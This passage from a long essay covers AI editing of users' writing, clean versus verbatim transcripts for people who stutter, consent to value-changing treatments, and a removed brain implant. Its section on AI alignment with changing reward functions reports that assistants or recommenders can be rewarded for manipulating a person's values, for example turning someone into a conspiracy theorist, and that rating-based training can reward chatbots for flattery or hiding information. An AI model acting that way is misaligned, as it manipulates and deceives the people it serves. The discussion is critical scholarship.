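The two studies seem to disagree about meaning. Van Nuenen found that originals and rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 on a similarity measure, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and concludes that the models mostly changed style and not content. But such a score depends heavily on a text's topic, so the rewrite of the student's conclusion about self-driving cars would probably have scored well too, even though it swapped the conclusion's two halves. The rewritten stories also used "because" and "therefore"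 less, and phrases such as "looking back" more. Narrators who had been in the middle of events now seemed to have already made sense of them. That change could be a serious fault in Ruth's statement, which should describe what she knew at the time.

### Marks an author may be glad to lose

Authors leave some traces in their writing that they don't want there. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained programs to identify which of eight groups a researcher belonged to by native language, using the abstract of a paper in English. The better program was right 73% of the time for papers published up to 2015 and 63% of the time for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the drop came before ChatGPT, perhaps because machine translation improved around 2016. When recent LLMs rewrote the abstracts, the traces faded more than they had over all those years, so LLMs could speed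 up a trend that began before them.

A Japanese researcher may be delighted when an assistant adds the "a" or "the" that reviewers complain is missing, while a British researcher may be annoyed that her edited abstract sounds American. British abstracts did become much harder to tell from American ones. An assistant that sees only the abstract can't know which features of the writing its author wants to keep.

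### Whether people can edit their style back in

People could let a model write the draft and then correct it themselves. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 people on texts where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. Participants wrote some texts alone. For the others, they supplied the details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and they edited it until it sounded like them. One participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another reduced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man".

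The edits brought the drafts closer to each person's unaided writing, as measured by a program that compares style (an effect size of 0.55). But the edited texts were still much closer to machine writing than to the person's own (1.43), and they resembled other people's edited texts more than their own author's unaided writing. Yet the participants rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as what they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work like this in future.

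The writers may be right and the program wrong. The program compared texts written for different tasks, so someone's apology may have looked unlike her just because her other texts were wedding vows. It also picks up habits that hardly anyone would miss if they were gone, such as how often a person writes "which". If a feature belongs to someone because she endorses it, her judgment should count for more than a measurement of her habits.

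But the writers gave that verdict after reading the machine's draft, and they never saw the apology they would have written without it. Their ratings are good evidence that they accepted the text, but weaker evidence that nothing of theirs was missing. Listeners who know how the speaker usually talks might notice more in the vows, but nobody asked them. The details in the texts were also invented, so no real relationship was at stake.

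### Sounding like the person someone hopes to be

Some assistants change a person's account of herself on purpose. Cognitive reframing is a therapeutic technique for replacing harsh thoughts with more balanced ones. "I'm a failure" might become "I had a setback". In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people, all but one of them graduate students, wrote about something stressful. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, with instructions to keep the writer's style.

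| Rating | Scale | Average change after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Fits who I am now | 1–5 | −1.29 |
| Fits who I hope to be | 1–5 | +0.61 |
| Feels like my own text | 1–5 | −1.93 |
| Negative feelings | 1–5 | −0.61 |

The loss of ownership isn't surprising, because the participants hadn't written the new text. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the relief might have come from rereading the story or from the passing of time. The opposite changes in the first two rows are more interesting.

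Participants called the rewrites "robotic" and "too grand", and a better imitation of their style would have solved part of the problem. But where a woman's present view of herself differs from the one she hopes to hold, a text that moves closer to the view she hopes for becomes less faithful to her present one. If she believes today that she is a failure, a sentence calling it a setback doesn't express her belief, however well it copies her style. If it did, she wouldn't need the exercise.

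Both views are hers, so it would be a mistake for engineers to treat the drop of 1.29 as a defect to remove. An assistant that never let that rating fall would leave her where she started, while raising only the second rating would give her words she can't yet say honestly. One participant stopped and said "Committing is hard" at a sentence in which they committed to embracing a unique identity.

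The participants' reactions differed for the same reason. One read the text aloud and heard "me affirming those things". Another found that so much positivity made "my dark side seem even darker". A third complained that the rewrite had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep", including the worry she had carried until the last moment. On Schechtman's account, people make their identity partly by choosing what goes into their story, but here GPT-4o had made that choice for them.

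Changing who is speaking may ease the conflict. A participant who asked of the first-person version, "Why are you trying to be me?", objected mainly to being given tasks in her own name. Another was open to suggestions from a different voice "as long as it doesn't pretend to be me". An assistant could leave a person's account as written and put the hopeful version underneath, addressed to "you". This wouldn't suit everyone, since one man who had met judgmental therapists liked the first person because it felt like hearing his own thoughts. Yang and colleagues suggest offering several versions with different amounts of optimism. They saw each participant only once, so they can't say whether people come to accept such a text over time or soon forget it.

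### What a clean transcript deletes

Speech-to-text software can edit a person's words before anyone reads them. A verbatim transcript keeps everything the speaker said. A clean transcript, which engineers also call "intended", leaves out "um", repeated words, false starts, self-corrections and laughter. Most people are happy to have their "ums" removed. But if Ruth told a detective that the man left "at nine, no, ten", a clean transcript would include only "ten", and a defense lawyer would want to know that she first said nine.

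Cleaning removes much more from the speech of people who stutter. Stuttering makes a person involuntarily repeat sounds, prolong them, or briefly be unable to produce any. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticize captioning systems that delete stuttered speech by default. Drawing on work at AImpower, a nonprofit for people who stutter, they report that many of them would like the option of verbatim captions, because they want others to get used to stuttering and want to appear as people who stutter. Christopher Constantino, a speech therapist who stutters, goes further, saying that "our pauses, hesitations, and silences carry semantic weight".

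A program can also misidentify stuttering. Some people switch words to avoid a block and sound fluent, while others pause on purpose. When people who stutter checked a widely used set of labeled recordings, they disagreed with the labels on more than a quarter of the clips. A system trained on those labels could delete an intentional pause.

Other people who stutter want their speech repaired. For *STEAMROLLER*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of them. Two-thirds said that stuttering made them harder to understand, especially at work, and two-thirds stressed that they needed instant correction in situations such as presentations and job interviews. The team built a system that transcribes stuttered speech, has GPT-4o repair the text, and reads it out in a copy of the speaker's voice. It turns "I never lost a pa- pa- passenger" into a fluent sentence in about three seconds. In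 a study with 23 people, satisfaction with the repairs averaged 4.30, apparently out of 5. But the system has to guess what the speaker meant, and a wrong guess would be spoken fluently in the speaker's voice.

Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists. Those who stutter generally found clean transcripts more useful because they wanted help with communicating. The therapists preferred verbatim transcripts, which they need to assess patients. The survey went out through therapists' networks, so it may have missed people who have no interest in therapy and are content to stutter openly.

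These findings don't really contradict what Tang and colleagues report, since a man can find clean text more useful on most days and still want to be able to switch it off. Many people in the survey also had the more basic complaint that voice assistants stop listening during a block, so the speaker never gets to finish. Neither kind of transcript addresses this problem.

### A setting that serves both

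Until recently, users could rarely choose reliably between verbatim and clean transcripts. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) explain in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* that speech recognition models learn from a mixture of both, with nothing to indicate which is which. The models therefore keep some hesitations and drop others unpredictably.

Their remedy is to train the model on the same recordings with both kinds of transcript, each tagged by kind. The model can then learn what is in a recording separately from what to write down, and the user can pick a tag to get that kind of transcript. Although the verbatim transcripts used in training were all in English, the model could also switch between the two kinds in German.

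Such a setting would let a man who stutters have clean captions for a job interview and verbatim ones among friends, and his therapist could make a verbatim transcript of the same recording. However, the markers that Wagner and colleagues added cover "um", laughter and coughs but not silent blocks, which would show only as gaps in the timing of the words. Companies would also have to decide who controls the setting in a meeting. The speaker has the best claim, because the captions represent him to everyone else. A deaf colleague who finds the repetitions tiring to read also has a reasonable claim, and could perhaps clean up the text on her own screen.

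### What a designer can do

The experiments show that telling a model to make minimal edits, the most obvious safeguard, isn't enough. A separate program could compare the original with the edited version and hold back any grammar correction that removes an "I", a "not" or a "perhaps" until the writer has reviewed it. This check is crude and would sometimes hold back a good correction, but it would catch removals, the changes users find hardest to prevent by instructing the model.

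The writer should also be able to see each change and refuse it. Deletions should be more prominent than additions, since someone rereading a finished letter can spot an unfamiliar phrase but not a missing one. A third of the people Xu and colleagues interviewed wanted to compare the original with the repaired version. Reviewing each change is a weak safeguard when there are 40, because most people will probably accept them all. Baumler and colleagues also worry that if a tool points out leftover machine style to people who already like their text, it may end up imposing an idea of how they should sound.

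An assistant could also learn from samples of the person's writing. None of these experiments tested that properly, though Yang and colleagues cite research in which using samples gave people a stronger sense of ownership. A sample could show the assistant that a woman always writes "can't". But like the calibrated film lists, this approach preserves whatever is in the record. Her emails to her boss would be a poor guide to writing a eulogy for her mother, and letters from a bad year might lead the assistant to keep her sounding miserable. She should choose the samples herself for each kind of writing and be able to remove them.

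In the research that Toyin and colleagues reviewed, clean text was the usual aim, often without any mention of the choice, so a product built on that research will probably produce clean text by default. A setting to change this only helps people who know about it, so it would be better to ask each speaker at the start whether they want clean text. The product should also keep the recording if the speaker agrees, and make the clean version from it, because software can't recover a deleted repetition from clean text alone.

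### How failure would show in measurements

User satisfaction would be a poor way to detect that editing has removed a person's voice. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, the heavy users noticed that their voice was gone but were as satisfied as people who wrote alone.

Word error rate, the usual score for transcripts, can penalize a program for keeping a speaker's exact words. It counts the words the program added, dropped or got wrong, and divides by the number of words in a reference transcript. Suppose a man says, "My, my, my name is, um, Peter," and asks for a verbatim transcript. The program writes down all seven words correctly. If the reference is the clean sentence "My name is Peter", the program has added three words to a sentence of four, for an error rate of 75%. A program that deleted the repeated words and the "um" would have an error rate of 0%.

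On one benchmark of recorded meetings, Wagner and colleagues found that about 60% of the reported error came from such differences in style. They suggest also measuring the share of words in the clean reference that the program missed, which here is zero. That measure shows whether the message got through but not whether a verbatim setting works, so a company would need to score each setting against a reference in the same style.

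For written text, several other measurements would help.

| What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Contractions, "I", and words such as "perhaps" | They fall much further than when the same people revise their own work |
| Conclusions before and after editing | Some reverse, or become more certain |
| Whether a program can match an edited text to its original | It does little better than chance |
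| Similarity between different users' texts | It rises after they start using the assistant |
| Changes that users undo | One person keeps restoring the same thing |

In the third test in van Nuenen's study, a program tried to match each rewrite to its original among all 300 by comparing their style. It found the right one 14.3% of the time for GPT-5.4's rewrites, but only 1.7% for Claude's and 1.0% for Gemini's. Random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. The texts were short, and a poor match doesn't prove that anyone lost something they valued.

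None of these signs is conclusive, because some people want the change. If a man asks for help making a cover letter more formal, the assistant should remove his contractions. The company can partly separate wanted changes from unwanted ones by asking a sample of users what they would want to keep, before they see any edit, much as the Cleveland Clinic asked patients before surgery. If a user says she wants to keep her jokes and the edited letter has none, the assistant has failed her, even if she gives it five stars.

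## Obtaining consent to a change that alters the person consenting

Some treatments change what a patient enjoys or cares about. Afterward, she may disagree with her earlier self about whether she should have consented, and her doctor needs some idea of which opinion counts. Editing a letter doesn't create this problem, because it doesn't change what the writer finds funny. If she misses the jokes that were cut, she can go back to the original.

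### What ordinary consent assumes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the usual standard in medicine, under which a patient's consent is valid if she is capable of deciding, has received the relevant facts, understands them and agrees voluntarily. Without valid consent, a doctor may not do anything substantial to a capable adult's body, even if every expert recommends it, unless other people are in serious danger. One defense of this rule, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, is that patients usually judge what is good for them better than doctors do and care about it more.

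That defense works best when the patient's values stay the same. A man considering a knee replacement wants to walk without pain and will still want that after the operation, so he can judge the result in advance by his present wishes. If a treatment might make him stop caring about walking, he can learn much less from his present wishes about how he will see the result.

More information doesn't always help. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) describes five cases based on real patients. In one, surgeons removed a cancer from a 55-year-old's mouth and rebuilt the area with skin from the forearm. Staff had explained in depth how this would affect eating, drinking and speaking. Six months later the patient agreed the explanation had been accurate, but felt a resentment that was hard to put into words. Another patient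 had a breast reconstructed after cancer and felt more comfortable with how it looked, but didn't feel that the body was their own.

Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon argue that a clinician who treats such decisions as ordinary will supply facts the patient can't use, while one who recognizes the difference has no way to tell whether she is helping. Five cases can't show how common this is, and disappointment can have simpler causes than a change in values. Someone who still struggles to eat and speak after six months might be disappointed for that reason alone.

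### Paul's argument about transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem famous in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. She calls an experience transformative if nobody can know what it is like before having it and it changes what the person values. In Paul (2019), Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire. You can learn everything a human can know about vampires and still not know what it is like to be one.

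Paul's argument is about rational choice. In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. A bet with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50, so someone who only wants to maximize expected winnings should take it. But the value of being a vampire depends partly on what it is like, so a person who has never been one can't put a number on it. Even if she could, she wouldn't know whether to use her current values or the ones she would have as a vampire. Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child.

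The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects the main replies. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling already knows a good deal about being a parent. Paul answers that parenthood may then not be transformative for that person. This is a fair answer, but it means a doctor can't make one list of transformative treatments for all patients, because whether a treatment is transformative depends on what each patient has lived through.

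Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that someone can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. They imagine a mystery box that pleases everyone who looks inside, though nobody can explain why. Looking inside seems perfectly rational. Rachel McKinnon makes a related point about gender transition. A person's present life may be so painful that she has good reason to transition without knowing exactly what life will be like afterward. Paul objects that people who choose this way rely on other people's judgments of value and so aren't choosing authentically. That standard is very demanding, since a patient in pain who trusts other patients' reports doesn't seem to be betraying herself.

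Paul's solution is to ask whether the person wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become. This question might suit someone deciding whether to travel for a year, but a depressed patient usually wants relief rather than discovery. It also doesn't help her choose between two treatments that would both transform her.

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, applies McKinnon's kind of reasoning to therapy with psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin, which can shift a person's values and personality. He argues that many patients can validly consent because they know that they want to escape their present condition and that the therapy is an effective way to do it. He also notes that most of the evidence for its effectiveness still came from small early trials. His argument seems right about relieving depression but is less convincing about side effects on the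 patient's values, since wanting to stop being depressed doesn't commit her to becoming more religious. A doctor should name such changes beforehand and ask about them separately.

Villiger also explains that gradual transformations are easier to consent to than sudden ones. A single psychedelic session can change a patient in an afternoon. Ordinary psychotherapy may change them just as much, but it takes months, and they can reconsider after every session. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit similarly advised taking big decisions in smaller steps, such as living with someone before marrying them. A clinic can often offer such a step by starting with a low dose or a trial period, although removing an implant later would need separate consent.

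One response to the whole debate, from a post on a BMJ blog, is that informed consent has never required people to know who they will become. This is correct as a description of medical practice, but it doesn't help a doctor decide what to do when the patient's earlier and later selves disagree.

### A pill that makes people glad they took it

Asking the later self may not settle whether a treatment was good for them, even if nearly everyone who has had it is glad, because the treatment has altered the person answering.

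Suppose a company sells a pill whose only effect is to make people glad they took it. A man who spends his savings on these pills will be glad he did. The company can truthfully advertise that every customer is satisfied, even though the pill has done nothing else for them. The mystery box has the same weakness, since the only evidence in its favor is that people approve of it after looking inside.

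Approval is evidence only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad result. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a treatment served a patient well by the values the patient had beforehand. If 90% of well-served patients approve afterward and only 30% of the others do, then one patient's approval raises the doctor's estimate to

0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

If the treatment itself makes people approve, so that 90% of both groups do, the estimate stays at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 50%. A survey of ten thousand satisfied patients wouldn't change the estimate either.

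Most real treatments fall somewhere between these two cases. Deaf children who grow up with a cochlear implant and deaf children who grow up signing may each be glad of the life they have, and their parents will love the person each child became. If both choices usually lead to approval, approval can't show which was better. The problem becomes more pressing when someone can predict approval. The encyclopedia's entry on consent mentions algorithms that might one day reliably predict that a patient will be glad of a treatment she is now refusing. A doctor who overruled her on that basis would also have to overrule people who refused the pill.

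Later approval deserves more weight if it lasts after the treatment's effects have worn off, or if the patient can explain it by something she already cared about. It also helps if she said beforehand what would count as a bad result. (Some disagreement between earlier and later answers is just tiredness or noise, as it may have been in the study of kidney choices.)

### Asking doctors to overrule a later refusal

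Some people know from experience that they will disagree with themselves. In bipolar disorder, a person may refuse treatment during an episode and wish afterward that someone had insisted. She can plan for this by writing a self-binding directive while she is well. In it, she describes the treatment she wants in a future severe episode and instructs clinicians to give it even if she refuses at the time. People also call these directives Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast. Laws in some parts of Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to allow for them.

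For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues asked 932 people with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder whether it was a good idea for a person's advance care plan to be binding "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of these, 565 also gave reasons the researchers could interpret.

| View of self-binding | All 932 | The 565 who gave clear reasons |
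|---|---|---|
| In favor | 719 (77%) | 463 (82%) |
| Unsure | 120 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| Against | 90 (10%) | 65 (12%) |

Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. Several described becoming a different person. Opponents were more divided. About half worried about practical matters, such as a plan going out of date, and 40% said their thinking during an episode is still valid. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and expected psychiatrists to press for a directive that covered mania as well as depression.

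The figures probably overstate support. The charity Bipolar UK emailed 20,134 people, and only 5.6% completed the survey or a parallel one for carers. The question also opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, and it didn't mention force. But many supporters were speaking from experience. Of the supporters who gave reasons, 36% had been detained involuntarily, compared with 25% of opponents.

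A common worry is that clinicians will enforce a directive too early, while the patient can still decide for herself. Some researchers have proposed enforcing it even then. Most people in the survey seemed to assume that clinicians would act only once she had lost the ability to decide, and many described that loss as a clear shift. Waiting for that loss is an important safeguard, because otherwise her earlier decision would override an ordinary change of mind. The answer from the respondent who liked mania suggests another safeguard, which is to let people bind themselves for depression but not for mania.

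Self-binding is easier to justify in bipolar disorder than it would be for Nora, the woman with anorexia who has two sets of values, because a bipolar episode usually ends. The person who signed the directive then has to live with what the clinicians did, and she can revoke the directive if she thinks they were wrong.

### Margo and the directive she can no longer revise

A person with advanced dementia will not recover and reconsider. The best-known case is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik visited. She read mysteries but jumped around at random, painted the same picture again and again, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

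The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the case of Margo, who has dementia, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that years earlier, while healthy, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure. Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life as a whole good. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thinks she can no longer form views about her life as a whole. He concludes that her earlier views still stand and that respecting her autonomy means following the document.

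Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995) that many people don't plan their lives around a grand design of this kind. They may also sign a directive knowing very little about dementia, perhaps picturing constant misery, and can't revise it when the reality turns out to be different. Dresser thinks doctors should treat the woman in front of them, who is enjoying herself.

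Saying that the Margo who signed the directive would not have regarded this cheerful woman as herself weakens the case for it. The philosopher Derek Parfit described someone who takes this view of himself, a young Russian socialist due to inherit a fortune who asks his wife to think of him as gone if he ever loses his ideals. If the later Margo is a different person, the earlier one has no more right to refuse antibiotics for her than for a neighbor. If they are the same person, the woman who signed is the one enjoying the later years, and she was wrong about how she would find them.

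Dresser has the better argument when the directive would end a life that the patient plainly enjoys. Dworkin's view is more persuasive when following the directive deprives the patient of little, for instance if Margo had asked her family never to put her on television. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has questioned how sharp Dworkin's distinction is, because some people with Alzheimer's can still value things, such as being useful to others, after they have lost the ability to plan. A doctor should look for such values before concluding that the patient's only values are those from before the illness.

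### Serving the earlier self, the later self or both

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematics. In most models of an assistant, a person has one fixed reward function. They instead write the reward as

*R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is what the assistant does and *s*′ is the state that follows. The new part is *θ*, the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action can change *θ* as well as the world. Two states of mind can give the same event different scores, so someone has to decide which of them to use.

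This example returns to the woman in the choir but gives her values that are easier to describe. She loves singing but complains of being tired. Her assistant can choose one of three plans for the next two years: leave her alone, persuade her to give up the choir and love quiet evenings, or help her cut down to a few concerts. Either of the last two would give her a homebody's values by the second year. The table shows invented two-year totals, with each year contributing half.

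| Plan | By the singer's values | By the homebody's values | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Persuade her to stay home | −12 | 12 | 0 |
| Cut down to a few concerts | 4 | 6 | 10 |

An assistant should leave her alone if it serves her earlier self, persuade her to stay home if it serves her later self, and help her cut down if it gives both equal weight.

One compromise is to add the two selves' totals. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a version of this, in which a person gives weights to her past, present and future selves and maximizes the weighted total. The result depends on the scale used for each self. If the homebody feels everything three times as strongly, her totals become −24, 36 and 18, and the sums become −14, 24 and 22, so persuasion scores highest. The assistant can't infer the right scale from her choices, for the same reason that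 it couldn't use the record of her evenings to separate the size of her preferences from how reliably she followed them. Paul also objects that this method treats a person's future selves like strangers voting in an election. And if the assistant leaves her alone, the homebody never exists, so it isn't clear why the homebody's score should count.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules an assistant could follow, none of which simply adds up what the person's different selves want. The table applies these rules to the choir example, assuming that she would have kept loving the choir without the assistant.

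| How the assistant judges a plan | Plan it picks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By the values she starts with | Leave her alone | Ignores any later change of mind |
| By the values she ends with | Persuade her | Rewards the assistant for changing her |
| Each year by her values that year | Leave her alone | Rewards influence if the plan is long enough |
| By her current values, one year ahead | Leave her alone | Misses harm that comes later |
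| By the values she would have had without it | Leave her alone | Gives up on helping her improve them |
| As in the third row, but its plan must not affect her values | Leave her alone | May rule out almost everything useful |
| By one set of values, chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| It must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values | Leave her alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

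The third rule sounds the most natural, since it tries to please her at every moment. Persuasion lowers her total by 11 points in the first year (−6 instead of 5), then raises it by one point each year after that (6 instead of 5). Over two years, the loss outweighs the gain. If the same plans ran for 13 years, persuasion would give her 66 points instead of 65, and the assistant would talk her out of singing.

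In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would score the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100, so influencing him produces a positive total by the third step. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time resemble the third rule. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to the second rule, and it can reward a chatbot for flattering people or hiding information from them.

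Six of the eight rules leave the singer alone, but that doesn't show that caution is the answer. The same numbers could describe a man who loves drinking by himself and who would be glad, once sober, that someone had persuaded him to stop. Those six rules would leave him drinking, as would a calibrated helper. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob, whose numbers also fit stories in which the influence seems welcome. The singer and the drinker differ in how singing and drinking affect a life, which the table doesn't record.

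This is a large part of why Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is one correct optimum. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every set of values the person could come to have. Their analysis assumes that the assistant already knows all those values and how its actions would change them, so better data wouldn't remove the ambiguity. The examples are tiny and show only that each rule can fail, not how often it would. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose values change.

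### Limits on how an assistant may change someone

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways preferences change. A man may stop wanting a drug when he learns that it damages the liver. An assistant can reasonably serve what he would want if he knew the facts. But someone can also drift into a new outlook, or choose one, without learning anything. Neither her old outlook nor her new one is then better informed, so asking what she would want with more information doesn't settle which one the assistant should serve.

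Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general assistant should aim to be a good assistant rather than to satisfy preferences. A good assistant admits it is unsure what someone values. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It also lets the person's values develop without manipulating them. For the singer, this would mean telling her what cutting down might be like and letting her decide. That seems much better than picking the highest total, though it still needs an account of where helping ends and manipulating begins. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide on such standards collectively.

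*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes five constraints on how the assistant may improve someone's well-being. It must not set her short-term wants too far against her deeper values, and she must not regret the outcome too much by the values she ends up with. It must limit its influence on her values and must not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

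The pill that makes people glad they took it would easily pass the second condition. The third is there to catch cases like this. The assistant compares her expected values at each time *t* with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no assistant at all, and calls the distance Δ<sub>*t*</sub>. Each Δ<sub>*t*</sub> must stay under one limit, and their sum must stay under another:

Δ<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ *δ*<sub>max</sub> and Σ Δ<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ *B*

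This would stop a pill that changed her a lot, but as written it would also stop many small, lasting changes, because it counts the same change again at every step. A permanent shift of 0.1 uses up a budget of 1 in ten steps, even if it came from a good piano teacher and she is delighted with it. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline open, and suggest that for education the baseline might be a human tutor. They also admit that comparing people with how they would have been without help is inadequate in cases such as addiction, where the course they are already on is the harm.

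### What an idealized self would want

A helper could appeal to a wiser version of both the earlier and the later self instead of choosing between them. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed. A doctor could ask what a single patient would want under the same conditions.

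The idea is appealing because people often say they would have chosen differently if they had known something, and they are usually glad when a friend corrects the mistake. It also seems to handle the pill, because a well-informed person who hasn't taken it would see that it does nothing else for her.

In his essay "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises doubts about deferring to an idealized version of oneself. A person can be idealized in many ways, depending on what she learns first, how long she reflects and which of her flaws the process corrects. These may lead to quite different people, and her present values may not determine which one to trust. An idealized self with a much larger mind might also want things the actual person finds alien. It is then unclear why she should defer to that self just because it began as her.

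Idealizing a person can therefore discard what made her values her own. Suppose the singer's choir is mediocre, and she stays because her late husband sang in it and because she is too shy to audition elsewhere. A better-informed, braver and less sentimental version of her would join a better choir. A helper that moved her there would be treating her shyness and her grief as errors to remove, though she might regard at least the grief as part of herself.

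A defender can reply that the extrapolation should follow the woman's own wishes about how to idealize her. If she wants to keep her sentimental attachments, the idealized version keeps them. This helps when she has settled views about which of her traits are flaws, but Nora doesn't. Extrapolating from the Nora who wanted children might lead to a mother of two, while starting from the Nora who wanted to be thin might lead to someone even more disciplined about food.

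Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it is far from clear how anyone would put the idea into practice. Carroll and colleagues see it as an example of choosing one set of values as correct, and they show that serving such values can lead a person away from them. In a case they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A helper that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and once he is a poet he can't stand being one.

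Milder forms of idealization are part of ordinary medicine. Nora's doctor can correct her false beliefs about what starvation does to her bones and wait to ask about the stimulator until she has eaten enough to think clearly. If she changes her mind, she will have done so herself and can say why. A program might predict the same answer faster, but acting on the prediction would change Nora before she had agreed to it.

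## Withdrawing something a person has come to depend on

A patient who joins an implant trial may sign one form that covers both implanting and removing the device. She signs before she has lived with it, but by the time surgeons remove it, she may rely on it every day or consider it part of herself.

The best-documented case involves a brain–computer interface (BCI), a device that reads brain activity and turns it into a signal or an action. A more common version of the problem appeared in 2025, when OpenAI removed a chatbot model that some people regarded as a friend.

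### A device that predicted seizures

Existing treatments fail to control seizures adequately in 30% to 40% of epilepsy cases. In a trial in Melbourne, surgeons gave 15 people with this kind of epilepsy an implant made by NeuroVista, a company in Seattle. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and a unit in the chest sent the recordings to a handheld device. Software learned which patterns tended to come before each patient's seizures. When those patterns appeared, the handheld device warned the patient with a light and a beep, leaving her to decide whether to take a drug or lie down somewhere safe.

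Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the patients, five in person and one by email.

| Patient | Confidence and control | Sense of self |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Felt more in control | Didn't think it had changed him as a person |
| 2 | Did things he or she wouldn't normally do | Called the effects a natural consequence of the algorithm |
| 3 | Felt she had no control | Felt different from everyone all the time, and became depressed |
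| 4 | Ignored the warnings | Didn't see the device as an integral part of himself or herself |
| 5 | Felt more confident in some respects | Reported nothing |
| 6 | Felt she could do anything | Said "it became me" |

Four of the six felt more confident, but only one described merging with the device. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that for most of them, the device changed how much control they had over daily life, not who they were. A sample of six is too small to show how common either reaction is.

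Patient 3's distress is surprising at first, because the device only recorded her brain activity. Postan (2020), in *Narrative Devices*, explains that information about a person's own brain can become material for her narrative identity. Before she had the device, Patient 3 kept epilepsy out of her story by pretending it didn't exist, and she felt strange only during a seizure, but with the device she felt sick all the time.

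The New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes a woman from the trial, Hannah Galvin, whose history closely matches hers. Galvin's warning light flashed constantly because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She was enormously relieved when surgeons took the device out.

Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors may decline to implant such devices in people who already struggle to fit an illness into their picture of themselves. One patient is weak evidence for this suggestion, and following it might exclude people who would benefit. Doctors could instead ask patients about this struggle beforehand and agree with them on an early date to reconsider.

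### Rita Leggett's device

Patient 6's words also appear in the New Yorker article, which attributes them to Rita Leggett. She had had epilepsy since birth, and as an adult had a seizure about once a week. No drug had worked. Surgeons implanted her device in November 2010, when she was 49. After that, whenever the warning light came on, she took medication early enough for it to take effect, and she stopped having seizures. The device worked that well for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial.

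In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money, and Leggett's neurologist told her that the device would have to come out. The researchers let her keep it as long as they could. According to *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again* (Tubig and Gilbert, 2023), she and her husband tried to buy it. They failed, partly because nobody would be left to adjust its settings or replace its batteries. She got no counseling after the device was removed. Frederic Gilbert contacted her in 2015, and she said no one else had asked how she felt. When a magazine reporter visited in January 2020, she wept and said, "I miss my device."

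These dates come from the magazine, and they are consistent. She had the implant for about three years. The six-year period mentioned in a later research paper about her is how long the interviews lasted.

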